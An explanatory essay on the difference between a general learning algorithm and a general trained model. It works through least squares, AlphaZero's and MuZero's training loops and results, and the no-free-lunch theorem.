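# Generality of a learning algorithm versus generality of the trained model

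## The learning algorithm, the training material and the trained model

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns training material into a trained model. For example, it might turn sorted emails into a spam filter, or practice games into a chess player. People call AI systems "narrow" or "general", and either word can describe the procedure, the material or the model, which need not be equally broad. In 2017, the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a game-playing program. DeepMind applied one procedure to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and each run produced a neural network for a single game. The procedure is fairly general but the networks are very narrow, so whether "AlphaZero" is general depends on which of them the name refers to.

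The ambiguity matters for safety. If a system is limited only by the training material its developers chose, different material could remove the limit without any change to the learning algorithm.

### One method, two lines

The same gap appears in a statistical method much older than AI. Least squares finds the straight line that runs closest to a set of points. It picks the slope a and the intercept b that make the squared errors, (y − ax − b)², as small as possible when summed over all the points. Suppose that three houses of 50, 100 and 150 square metres sold for 150,000, 250,000 and 350,000 euros. Least squares returns the line price = 2,000 × area + 50,000. Suppose also that three patients aged 30, 50 and 70 have blood pressures of 115, 125 and 135. The same method now returns pressure = 0.5 × age + 100. (Real points would scatter around the line; these invented ones sit exactly on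 it.)

Neither line gives usable predictions for the other task. The house line predicts a blood pressure of 170,000 for a 60-year-old, and the blood-pressure line predicts a price of 150 euros for a 100-square-metre flat. Fitting one line to all six points does not help either, because a line has only one output for each input, and the input 50 would need to give both 150,000 for a house and 125 for a patient.

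Least squares itself has limits too. Hours of daylight rise and fall over the year, so no straight line can follow them, however many days of measurements are used.

### What goes in and what comes out

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, write A(S) for the rule that a learning algorithm A returns when it receives the training data S. With D for the training material and θ (the Greek letter theta) for the numbers that come out, this becomes

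A(D) = θ

In the housing example, D is the list of sales and θ is the pair of numbers 2,000 and 50,000, which are the model's *parameters*. The parameters and the form of the model, here a straight line, together determine the model's output for every input. The resulting function is usually written f_θ.

A includes the arithmetic of fitting, the form of the model, and the settings that designers choose before training starts, which engineers call *hyperparameters*. MLweb's *Learning algorithms*, a short online reference, distinguishes hyperparameters, which the user tunes, from parameters, which the algorithm determines. The hyperparameters that Plaat (2026) lists in *Learning to Play* for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program, include 25,000 practice games in each round of training and batches of 2,048 positions.

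Design choices of this sort give an algorithm an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate the need for one with a newcomer to a Pacific island who has to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya will be tasty. One rule gives the right answer for each papaya the newcomer has already tried and "not tasty" for all the rest. It makes no mistakes on the training data, yet in their example it misjudges half the papayas on the island, so a model's competence has to be measured on new cases. Restricting the candidate rules in advance, say to those that predict "tasty" within one range of colour and one range of softness, guards against this failure if there are enough examples.

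D can take several forms. For the lines and the papayas, it is a list of examples with the right answers. In *reinforcement learning*, it is an environment in which the system acts and receives rewards or penalties, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make actions that earned more reward more likely. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) defines the algorithm as something that takes an environment as input and returns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. The survey's formal description of an environment includes the reward function, which is a good reason to count the objective as part of D.

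*Self-play* is reinforcement learning in which a system generates its own experience by playing against itself. Its designers supply no example games, so for chess, D consists only of the rules and a score for winning, drawing or losing.

Whatever its form, D can restrict a model as tightly as A does. *The Anatomy of a Learning Algorithm*, course notes from the University of Edinburgh, gives the example of a model that can process a certain kind of input but never learns about it because that input was kept out of the training data.

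Most current AI models are *neural networks*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these as layers of connected nodes, where a number called a weight gives the strength of each connection. The weights make up most of θ. A large network has billions of parameters, compared with two for a straight line. When the network's output is wrong, the algorithm changes the weights a little to reduce the error, and it repeats this over many examples. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs of the same A on the same D seldom end at exactly the same θ, a detail the equation leaves out.

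*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on new material. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general-purpose model that developers train further on a large collection of radiological images. This changes the parameters, so the result is strictly a new model, even if it keeps the old product name. A *frozen* model is one whose parameters no longer change in use.

### Two claims that sound alike

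Consider two sentences. "For every game there is a network that plays it well." "There is a network that plays every game well." They use almost the same words in a different order, and they differ as "every lock has a key" differs from "one key opens every lock". In logical notation, with g for a game:

- ∀g ∃θ: f_θ plays g well
- ∃θ ∀g: f_θ plays g well

A general trained model implies a general learning algorithm, since a network that can play every game can be used for each one. But a general algorithm does not necessarily produce a general model.

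When one algorithm produces all the networks, the first sentence is a claim about that algorithm: for each game g there is training material D_g such that A(D_g) plays g well. The second is a claim about a single model. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, supply evidence for the first. They used the same network architecture and nearly the same settings for all three games, and they trained "a separate instance" of AlphaZero for each. The outcome looks like this:

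| Network trained on | Plays chess well | Plays shogi well | Plays Go well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | yes | no | no |
| Shogi | no | yes | no |
| Go | no | no | yes |

Every column contains a "yes", so the first claim is true for these three games, but the second is false because no row contains only "yes" entries. Plaat notes that neither the chess network nor the shogi network can play Go well. One obstacle is that the Go network's outputs stand for places to put a stone, and none of them means moving a knight. DeepMind also began each run from random parameters, so nothing from the chess run carried over to Go.

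The table does not rule out a network that plays all three games. Somebody would have to produce it, most likely by including all three games in D, and success with each game separately is weak evidence about how well that would work.

A learning algorithm can master more games without producing a more general model if it trains a separate network for each one. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that matched it in the three board games without being given their rules and set a new record for average scores across 57 Atari video games. Each Atari game adds a column and a row to the table, but every row still has only one "yes". *Keep the Future Human* (2023) makes a much broader claim, that for nearly any well-defined task a person can do, developers could probably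 construct a score and train a narrow AI to do it better. If so, training methods are extremely general, even though each resulting system could still be narrow.

### The scope of the algorithm and the scope of the model

The *scope of the algorithm* is the range of tasks for which a run of the algorithm yields a competent model, possibly a different model each time. The *scope of the model* is the range of tasks that one trained model does competently without further training. Written out:

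- scope(A) = the tasks t for which there is some D such that A(D) is competent at t
- scope(θ) = the tasks t at which f_θ is competent as it stands

The scope of an algorithm is therefore the union of the scopes of all the models it can produce. A model can be much narrower than the algorithm that produced it, but not broader. For example, least squares can handle house prices, blood pressure and many other roughly linear relationships, but each line it returns handles only one.

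The scope of a learning algorithm and the scope of a trained model both depend on what counts as competent, since beating a world champion takes much more skill than playing legal moves. The algorithm's scope also depends on resources. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the practice games, and a task within the algorithm's scope on that hardware may be outside it on a student's laptop.

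The phrase "without further training" excludes fine-tuning from a model's scope but not *in-context learning*, in which a model improves at a new task from examples or experience in its input or memory while its parameters stay the same.

### The system around the model

People often use systems that contain more than a model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. When AlphaZero plays, it combines a network with the rules of the game and a *tree search*, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, guided by the network's estimates. Plaat attributes around 2,000 Elo rating points of AlphaGo Zero's strength to the search. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one.

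A system can also be broader than any model inside it. If a programmer put the chess, shogi and Go networks behind one menu, the resulting program would play three games, and each network would still play one. (The "learned model" in the title of the MuZero paper is something else again: a part of the trained network that predicts what matters for planning, such as rewards, after each imagined move.)

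### How one name gets both labels

UiO-BMI's *Introduction to machine learning models and algorithms* cites definitions that Dietterich gave in 1998. Under these definitions, logistic regression, a common statistical method, is a learning algorithm, and logistic regression with specific parameter values is a model. The introduction also notes that people sometimes use "learning algorithm" and "model" interchangeably.

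Confusion between the learning algorithm and the trained model has affected descriptions of AlphaZero more than those of most systems. Silver and colleagues call it a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) classes it as "a narrow-AI program" even though it plays three games, on the ground that such programs cannot carry their skill from one field into another. Both descriptions are defensible, because the first is about the learning algorithm and the second fits each trained network. The second is wrong only in treating AlphaZero as one program that plays three games, since each network plays only one.

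People make the opposite mistake about language models, which learn from large amounts of text. *Keep the Future Human* notes that some people call these models narrow because their training has one objective, predicting words. That describes only part of D, which also includes text on an enormous range of subjects. The trained models can summarise documents, write computer code and do much else. Training with a single objective can therefore produce a broad model, just as a general algorithm can produce a narrow one.

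Standard definitions of narrow AI do not always distinguish the learning algorithm, the training material and the trained model. The glossary in Bengio and colleagues' report applies the term to a model or system "designed to perform only one specific task or a few very similar tasks", such as playing chess. *Keep the Future Human* defines narrow AI by what its developers deliberately trained it to do, its need for retraining and its small range of abilities. A chess network meets all of these criteria. The criteria can conflict when a model turns out to do things that nobody designed or trained it to do, and the purpose of the training is then a poor guide to the model's scope.

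Several questions remain. How general are algorithms such as AlphaZero's, and how much did their designers have to adapt by hand for each game? Has a trained game network learned anything that would be useful elsewhere? Which features of training material make one model broad and another narrow, and does the distinction between algorithm and model still hold for models that keep learning after training? There is also a dispute over whether generality belongs to the ability to acquire skills or to the skills themselves. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) calls skills merely the "crystallized output" of intelligence. The practical questions are how much safety a developer gains by restricting D while keeping A general, and whether the law should classify the method, the data or the model.

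## How AlphaZero and MuZero produce a separate network for each game

AlphaZero learns in a loop. The current network uses tree search to play games against itself, and training on those games produces a slightly stronger network, which plays the next games. DeepMind ran this loop separately for chess, shogi and Go, starting from scratch each time.

Silver and colleagues first described AlphaZero in a preprint in December 2017. A year later they published a fuller account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in *Science*. The algorithm is essentially the same in both papers, but the second reports a much longer training run for Go and a new set of matches.

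### AlphaZero's loop

The network takes a board position s and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The first output, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The second, v, estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, with 0 for a draw. The parameters θ start random, so at first both outputs are useless.

Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search* instead of choosing a move directly from p. The search is made up of many short simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The program applies the network to that position, adds it to the tree, and uses the resulting v to update the average value of every move along the line. In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for every move it plays.

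A formula determines which branch a simulation follows. DeepMind released pseudocode with the Science paper, and erenon (2018), in *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, posted a copy online. Each move a gets the score

Q(a) + C · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

and the simulation takes the move with the highest score. Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, and P(a) is the probability that the network gave it. The count n(a) is the number of earlier simulations that tried the move, and N is the number that passed through the position as a whole. C is about 1.25 and grows slowly with N. The second term is large for moves that have a high probability and few visits. It shrinks with every visit, so the results of the search gradually outweigh the network's first estimate. In training games the program also mixes random noise into P at the current position, with a weight of 25%, so that the search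 sometimes explores moves with a low probability.

Conventional chess programs instead use alpha-beta search, which assumes the best reply at every step and passes a single evaluation up the tree. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging evaluations works better with a neural network. The network's errors on individual positions tend to cancel out, whereas alpha-beta search carries the largest errors up to the root.

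After 800 simulations, the share of visits that each move received forms a new list of probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a game the program picks at random in proportion to π, which gives the training games some variety, and after that it plays the most visited move. When the game ends, the rules give the outcome z, which is −1, 0 or 1. Every position in the game then has two targets, its own π and the final z, and training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

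l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second multiplies each entry of π by the logarithm of the matching entry of p, adds up the products and negates the sum, which is smallest when p equals π. The third term penalises large weights, with c set to 0.0001. Each training step uses 4,096 positions drawn from the most recent million games, and a full run has 700,000 steps.

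### One position with invented numbers

Suppose that White has only three legal moves, A, B and C. All the numbers that follow are invented, and the example leaves out the random noise. The network returns p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and v = 0.2, a slight advantage for White. After 100 simulations, the search might look like this. (The averages run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, as in the pseudocode.)

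| Move | P | Visits n | Average value Q | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 62 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.3 | 32 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.1 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The next simulation follows B, although the network gave A twice the probability. If B continues to do well, the 800 visits might end up as 184 for A, 600 for B and 16 for C, which gives π = (0.23, 0.75, 0.02). White plays B and eventually wins, so z = 1.

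The first term of the loss is then (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. With natural logarithms, the second is −(0.23 log 0.6 + 0.75 log 0.3 + 0.02 log 0.1) = 1.07. Leaving aside the penalty on weights, the total is 1.71. Training raises v and shifts probability from A to B. If a later version of the network returns p = (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) and v = 0.4 for the same position, the loss is 0.36 + 0.76 = 1.12. The second term reaches its minimum of 0.63 when p and π are identical.

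A single win for White is weak evidence that an earlier position favored White, since Black may have blundered much later. But the network's parameters θ have to fit millions of positions at once, so the effects of such blunders tend to average out.

The loop improves the network because π is usually better than p. The network produces p from the current position alone, while π also draws on hundreds of evaluations of later positions. Training brings p closer to π, so the next search starts from a better p. All the information about chess comes ultimately from the rules, which determine the legal moves, the position after each move and the result of the game. If DeepMind supplies the rules of Go instead, with matching inputs and outputs, the same loop produces a Go network.

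### What the three games share

The largest part of the network, its body, has the same design for all three games. The Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero* page describes it as one layer followed by 19 *residual blocks*, which are pairs of layers whose input is added back to their output. Each layer slides 256 filters, each covering three by three squares, across the board. These figures imply about 1.2 million weights per block and about 22 million across the 19 blocks. The number doesn't depend on board size, because each filter uses the same weights on every square.

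The network's input and output do depend on the game. The input is a stack of *planes*, which are grids the size of the board with one number per square. In chess, for example, one plane marks the squares where the current player has pawns, and another marks the knights. Each position takes 14 planes, one for each of the six kinds of piece per player and two for repeated positions. The input includes the last eight positions, which makes 112 planes. Seven more hold the colour to move, the move count, castling rights and the number of moves without progress, for a total of 119. Go needs 17, two for each of the last eight positions and one for the colour to move. Shogi needs 362, mainly because it has more kinds of piece and players can put captured pieces back on the board.

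The networks' outputs also differ between games. In chess, the network assigns a probability to each of 73 kinds of move from each of 64 squares, or 4,672 in all, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. Shogi has 139 kinds of move on 81 squares, or 11,259 in all. Go has 362 possible outputs, one for placing a stone on each of 361 points and one for passing.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
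|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | | | |
| Loss and update rule | same | same | same |
| Tree search, simulations per move | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Design of the network body | same | same | same |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Positions per step | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| **Set for each game** | | | |
| Rules | chess | shogi | Go |
| Input planes | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Move outputs | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
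| Exploration noise, α | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Longest training game, in moves | 512 | 512 | 722 |
| Initial learning rate (2018) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Parameters θ | own random start | own random start | own random start |

The noise setting α controls how evenly the random noise spreads over the moves. DeepMind scaled it in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves, so it is smallest for Go. The preprint describes the noise as the only hyperparameter that varied between games. In the Science paper, Silver and colleagues also list the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

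The choice of encoding seems to have mattered little. Silver and colleagues also tried a plain list of moves for chess and shogi instead of the grid of squares. Training was slightly slower, but the final strength was almost identical. People disagree about how much knowledge of each game these settings build in.

DeepMind had to remove several features of AlphaGo Zero, the earlier Go program, before the method could cover three games. AlphaGo Zero rotated and mirrored each position to make eight training examples, which is valid in Go but not in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. It also predicted the probability of winning, whereas AlphaZero predicts the expected result, which allows for draws. DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings automatically for Go, and it reused them for all three games. AlphaZero also simplified the training loop by always using the latest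 parameters for self-play, whereas in AlphaGo Zero a new network took over self-play only if it beat the previous best by a margin of 55%.

Each game has its own network for the reason shown in the last row of the table. The bodies of the networks have the same shape, so DeepMind could have copied 22 million weights from the chess network into the Go network, but it started again from random weights.

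### Training costs and match results

The 2017 and 2018 AlphaZero papers agree on the training figures for chess and shogi but differ widely on Go. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, asked on a mailing list whether the new Go figures were a typing error. The new figures are probably correct, since the main text of the 2018 Science paper also gives 13 days, and its timing for an earlier milestone in the Go run is consistent with that. The second Go network learned from nearly seven times as many games as the first, over the same number of training steps.

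| | 2017 preprint | 2018 Science paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chess training | 9 hours, 44 million games | 9 hours, 44 million games |
| Shogi training | 12 hours, 24 million games | 12 hours, 24 million games |
| Go training | 34 hours, 21 million games | 13 days, 140 million games |
| Chips for self-play | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Chips for updating the network | 64 | 16 |
| Chess against Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
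| Shogi against Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | won 91.2% of games |
| Go against AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | won 61% of games |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |

The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs for neural networks. Multiplying the 5,000 chips used for self-play by the training hours in the Science paper gives about 45,000 chip-hours for chess, 60,000 for shogi and 1.56 million for Go.

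Stockfish and Elmo were the computer champions in chess and shogi, and each contains a lot of knowledge that people wrote specifically for its own game. Stockfish scores features such as king safety and pawn structure, and looks up the perfect move in endgames with six pieces or fewer. It examined about 60 million positions a second in the 2018 match, compared with 60,000 for AlphaZero.

The first chess match drew criticism, partly because of its conditions. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, and the players had a fixed minute per move, which is unusual in tournaments. In the 2018 match, Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores with 32 gigabytes, following the settings of a championship final. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings, and it beat Stockfish when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking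 time. These results make it hard to attribute the first win to the match conditions alone.

The version of AlphaGo Zero that lost to AlphaZero in 2018 had trained for 700,000 steps, the same number as AlphaZero, but DeepMind had trained its strongest version of AlphaGo Zero for 3.1 million. The match is therefore better evidence that the method does not need Go's symmetries to reach the same level than that AlphaZero was the strongest Go program in existence.

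DeepMind repeated the training several times, and all the runs reached a similar strength. These runs are better evidence of the algorithm's scope than a single success, which might have depended on a lucky random start.

### How MuZero plans without a simulator

AlphaZero's search needs a *simulator*, a program that applies the rules exactly to every imagined move. Many practical problems have no such program. MuZero learns a substitute from experience. Its network has three parts, which Schrittwieser and colleagues write as functions:

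- Representation: s⁰ = h_θ(o₁, …, o_t)
- Dynamics: r^k, s^k = g_θ(s^(k−1), a^k)
- Prediction: p^k, v^k = f_θ(s^k)

The representation function h turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers called the hidden state, s⁰. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action a, and returns a predicted reward r and the next hidden state. The prediction function f returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does, but its input is a hidden state rather than the board. The index k counts imagined steps, so k = 3 when the search has applied g three times to look three moves ahead.

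To train the three functions together, the program takes a moment t from a recorded game and the moves that followed it. It applies h once and then g for each of the next K moves, and it compares the predictions at every step with what the search and the game produced at that point:

l(θ) = Σ l^p(π_(t+k), p^k) + Σ l^v(z_(t+k), v^k) + Σ l^r(u_(t+k), r^k) + c‖θ‖²

The first two sums run from k = 0 to K and the third from 1 to K, and DeepMind set K to 5. The reward the system received is u, and l^p, l^v and l^r measure the errors in probabilities, value and reward. With K = 0, the formula reduces to AlphaZero's loss. The hidden state only has to contain whatever is useful for predicting good moves, values and rewards, so it doesn't need to resemble a real position.

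AlphaZero's search used the rules for three purposes, and MuZero replaces each of them:

- **The position after a move.** AlphaZero calculated it with the simulator. MuZero predicts a new hidden state with g.
- **Legal moves.** AlphaZero removed illegal moves everywhere in the tree. MuZero removes them only at the current position, where the game supplies a list. Deeper in the tree it relies on p, which soon assigns almost no probability to moves that never occur in training.
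- **The end of the game.** AlphaZero stopped at a final position and took the result from the rules. MuZero's search can continue past the end, and its training teaches the network to go on predicting the same value there.

MuZero removes the rules only from the trained player's search. During training, a program still has to use them to run the real games, reject illegal moves and determine who won. In the equation A(D) = θ, the rules of chess therefore remain part of the training material D.

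In Atari games a system collects points throughout, and an episode can last 30 minutes, so the final result is a poor target for v. MuZero's target is the sum of the rewards from the next ten steps and the search's estimate of the rewards after that, discounted by a factor of 0.997 per step. If, for example, the player earns 10 points at the fourth step and nothing else within the ten steps, and the search estimates 500 points to come after them, the target is 0.997³ × 10 + 0.997¹⁰ × 500, or about 495.

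Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero's learned model with AlphaZero's perfect simulator in Go. MuZero matched AlphaZero even with ten seconds of search time per move, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. On Atari, longer searches helped much less, and scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations. The researchers suggest that the learned model is less accurate on Atari.

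Later work supports that explanation. For *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained five MuZero networks, one each for Go on a small board, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added a decoder that translates hidden states back into pictures of the board or screen. For the two board games, the pictures stayed accurate for a few imagined moves and were blurry after 20. For the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts blurred or disappeared sooner. The networks still played well because the search averages over many lines of play and corrects some of the errors. Very large searches, however, made play worse. These networks were much smaller than DeepMind's, whose errors may differ in size, but the contrast between board games and Atari is consistent with DeepMind's results.

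### Settings for board games and for Atari

MuZero is one algorithm in that it uses the same three functions, form of loss and search for every game. It has two main sets of settings, one for board games and one for Atari.

| Setting | Board games | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
| Positions per training step | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Input | last 8 positions (100 in chess) | last 32 screen images and actions |
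| Extra layers to shrink the image | no | yes |
| Rewards | final result only | points during play |
| Discount per step | none | 0.997 |
| Target for v | final result | ten steps of rewards plus an estimate |
| Error measure for v | squared error | cross-entropy over 601 categories |
| Reward term in the loss | left out | included |
| Choice of training positions | all equally likely | more often those with large value errors |
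| Stored experience | last million games | last 125,000 sequences of 200 moves |
| Chips for training and for play | 16 and 1,000 | 8 and 32 per game |

Most of the differences come from the games themselves. An Atari player has at most 18 actions, so a search of 50 simulations covers them adequately. Scores range from 21 points in Pong to more than 1.6 million in Atlantis, and squared errors on such different scales made training less stable. MuZero rescales values by the lowest and highest found in the current search tree, so the search does not require each game's maximum score.

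In chess, AlphaZero's input included a count of moves without progress, because a game is drawn after 50 of them. For MuZero, DeepMind lengthened the input history to 100 positions so that the network could predict draws correctly. That change drew on knowledge of the rules of chess. A chart in DeepMind (2020) shows the required prior knowledge falling from human games, domain knowledge and rules for the first AlphaGo to none of these for MuZero. The chart is accurate for MuZero's search, but the settings still contain some knowledge of the games.

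### MuZero's results

DeepMind compared MuZero with AlphaZero on the board games, using 800 simulations per move for both. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, even though its network did less computation for each position in the search tree.

For Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues report a normalised score, which is 0% for random play and 100% for a human tester:

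normalised score = (MuZero − random) / (human − random)

In Pong, random play scores −20.71, the tester 14.59 and MuZero 21, so MuZero's normalised score is 118%. Across the 57 games, MuZero's median was 2,041% and its mean 4,999%. The previous best method, R2D2, had a median of 1,921% and a mean of 4,025%, and MuZero beat it in 42 games. Training took 12 hours and 20 billion screen frames per game. MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that uses less data, repeats the search on old games with newer parameters to get better training targets. With 200 million frames per game, it reached a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier method on that amount of data.

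Averages in the thousands of per cent conceal some failures. In the game-by-game scores from Schrittwieser and colleagues, MuZero is above the human tester in 51 games and below in six:

| Game | Random play | Human tester | MuZero | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0% |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0.4 | 0% |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 3% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 15,300 | 22% |
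| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 57 | −11% |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 | −101% |

MuZero's trained networks did worse than random play in Skiing and Solaris. If competence means matching the human tester, MuZero with these settings and this amount of training is competent at 51 of the 57 games. An average over all the games cannot show this, because one very high score, such as the 28,000% in Time Pilot, can offset many zeros.

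Results also varied between runs on the same game. DeepMind trained MuZero ten times on each of five games. In Ms. Pacman the final scores were fairly close, with a mean of 210,060 and a standard deviation of 15,521. In Q*bert the mean was 237,394 and the standard deviation was 193,266, and the run reported in the main results scored only 72,276. The same algorithm trained on the same game can therefore produce networks of very different strength, so a single run is an unreliable guide to what the algorithm can do.

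For these results, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained "one model for each different Atari game or board game", which means at least 60 networks for the 57 Atari games, chess, shogi and Go. Even two Atari games with the same screen size, actions and settings had separate parameters, although their input and output formats would have allowed a shared network, unlike those of chess and Go. The paper notes that researchers could in principle train one model on several games, and that they could test a trained model on games it had never encountered, but it leaves both experiments to future work.

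## How general the learning algorithm is

MuZero's learning algorithm produced networks that beat a human tester at 51 Atari games and matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go. That is a wide range, but a theorem from the 1990s shows that no learning algorithm can do well at every possible task. The theorem gives equal weight to all conceivable tasks, however, and most of those are nothing like the tasks people care about.

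### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert published the *no-free-lunch theorem* for learning from examples in 1996, and a year later he and William Macready published a version for search. Both theorems show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average, as Wolpert summarizes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings. Before each bowl, they guess whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), based only on how the earlier bowls turned out. There are 2³ = 8 possible three-morning histories. A learning algorithm specifies a guess for each of seven possible pasts (nothing yet, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN), so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible algorithms.

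The table shows how many wrong guesses three of them make. "Repeat" guesses T on the first day and then copies the last bowl. "Reverse" also starts with T, but then guesses the opposite of the last bowl.

| What happens | Repeat | Reverse | Always T |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
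| NNN | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** | **12** |

Each algorithm gets 12 of its 24 guesses wrong. It makes no mistakes on one history, one mistake on each of three, two mistakes on each of another three, and three mistakes on the last. The other 125 algorithms have the same record because, whatever has happened so far, half of the histories still possible continue with T and half with N, so either guess is right half the time. Repeat looks more sensible than Reverse only because people expect tomorrow's oatmeal to resemble today's. Giving all eight histories equal weight removes that expectation.

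Wolpert's favourite illustration is *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. A researcher tests each candidate on examples held back from training and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors. "Anti-cross-validation" is the same procedure, except that the researcher keeps the candidate that makes the most errors. Over all possible problems, anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation as often as it does worse.

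Sterkenburg and Grünwald also state a weaker result that involves no averaging. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. No single algorithm can therefore learn everything that is learnable from a limited set of examples, because every algorithm needs an inductive bias, and any such bias is wrong for some tasks.

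### Real tasks are not random

The usual objection to weighting all possible histories equally is that this describes a world in which nobody could learn anything. Over 100 mornings instead of three, nearly all the possible histories would look like coin tosses, and past breakfasts would not help to predict whether the next one would be oatmeal.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million T's in a row have a very short program ("print T a million times"), whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings of zeros and ones of a given length can be shortened by k bits or more. That is at most one string in 512 for 10 bits, and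 about one in 500 million for 30 bits. An average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over data with no pattern.

Real datasets are different. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of tables and photographs, and the results were far smaller than random labels would allow. Data with short descriptions are also easier to learn from. With probability 1 − δ, a rule h satisfies

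error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((K(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K(h) is the length in bits of a program for the rule and n is the number of training examples. Take 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01. For a rule that fits into 1,000 bits, the error on new cases is at most 5.9 percentage points higher than in training. For a rule of 100,000 bits the margin is 59 points, which guarantees almost nothing. The formula is the same for oatmeal, chess and X-rays. It does not promise that a short rule will fit the data, though. Whether one does depends on the world.

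A single learning algorithm could then work in many fields if it is biased towards simple rules. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with networks designed for pictures. They took tables of data on subjects such as online advertising clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the design was badly suited to the task, yet the networks predicted well. The researchers also found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained language models with random weights produced simple repetitive sequences more often than expected by chance. Some of the bias must therefore come from the network design, which is part of A, and not from the text in D.

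Wolpert replies that it is not enough to show that real problems are not uniformly distributed, because an uneven distribution could favour any algorithm, including the perverse ones. Someone must also show which algorithms the real distribution favours, and he objects that work based on Kolmogorov complexity simply assumes an answer. He is right that mathematics alone cannot establish that the world is compressible. But whether a learning algorithm is general enough to be useful depends on the tasks people actually have, and researchers can measure how compressible those are. Even so, a model may be unable to solve a simple task. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the network design behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input and fail at some simple problems with a recursive structure.

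### Algorithms that take assumptions as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald have a different reply. The theorem treats a learning algorithm as a function of the data alone, but many standard methods need a second input, a set of candidate rules to choose from. With H for that set, the equation from the first section becomes

A(D, H) = θ

Least squares, which chooses the rule in H with the smallest squared error, fits the hours of daylight over a year poorly if H contains straight lines and well if H contains sine waves. The theorem applies to each combination of least squares with a particular H, and each combination fails on some data. It does not show that minimizing training error is no better than maximizing it. Given enough examples and a suitable H, the rule with the smallest training error performs almost as well as the best rule in H, while the rule with the largest training error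 does not.

This justification is always relative to H, so a good method still gives a bad result if H is badly chosen. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) notes that no choice of H is justified in every situation.

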